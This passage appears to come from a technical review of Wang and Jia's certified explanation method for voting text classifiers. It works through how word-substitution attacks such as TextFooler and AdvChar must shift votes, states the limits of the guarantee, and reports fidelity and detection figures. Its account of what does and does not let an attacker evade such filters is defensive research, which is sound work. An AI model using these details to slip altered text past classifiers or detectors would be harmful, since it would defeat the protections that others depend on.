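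where d is the number of words. This is close to what LIME's coefficients measure, but LIME makes copies just for the explanation, while here the copies *are* the classifier. The scores add up exactly to the winning label's share of the vote, and they take almost no extra computing.

An attacker who changes a few words can only affect selections that include at least one of them. Suppose a text has 100 words and two possible labels, each selection contains 20 words, and the vote is 80% to 20%. To reverse the result, the attacker has to switch at least 30% of all selections. One changed word isn't enough, because it appears in only 20% of them. Two changed words reach 36%, so nearly all of those selections have to switch. For each changed word, at least 69% of the selections that contain it must then vote for the new label. Both words therefore stand out, since the average of this share over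 all words is between 50% and 56%.

Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker changes at most T words and the vote changes, at least a certain number of the changed words must be among the e most important words in the new explanation. They compute that number for each text, with 99% confidence by default. It grows if the explanation lists more words or the classifier votes on more selections, and shrinks as T grows. The guarantee covers explanation-preserving attacks like AdvChar if they change at most T words.

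The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the voting classifier. An ordinary BERT filter with LIME on top gets nothing from it.
- It depends on the margin of the vote on the original text. If the vote was close, the certified number can be zero, and those are the easiest texts to attack.
- A filter receives only the altered text, so it can't work out the number for the message in front of it. The guarantee describes how the system does on known clean texts.
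- It says where the changed words would be if there had been an attack, and not whether there was one. Every honest message has a top five as well.

Wang and Jia also measured deletion fidelity before and after TextFooler attacks, as the share of texts whose label changes when the top 10% of words are deleted:

| Texts | Their method, clean | Their method, attacked | LIME, clean | LIME, attacked |
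|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 37% | 68% | 13% | 10% |
| Long film reviews | 60% | 98% | 6% | 28% |
| News | 18% | 91% | 2% | 20% |

The rise for Wang and Jia's method matches what Crothers and colleagues found for integrated gradients. LIME's figures rose on two of the three sets. Its scores were low partly because Wang and Jia ran it on the base classifier instead of the vote, which would have taken too many queries to explain.

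The news row is the most promising for detection. Flagging every article whose label changes would catch 91% of the attacks, but it would also flag 18% of the clean articles. On long film reviews, the same rule would flag 60% of the clean texts. TextFooler isn't designed to control the explanation, so these figures don't measure how well the rule would work against an attacker who knew it.
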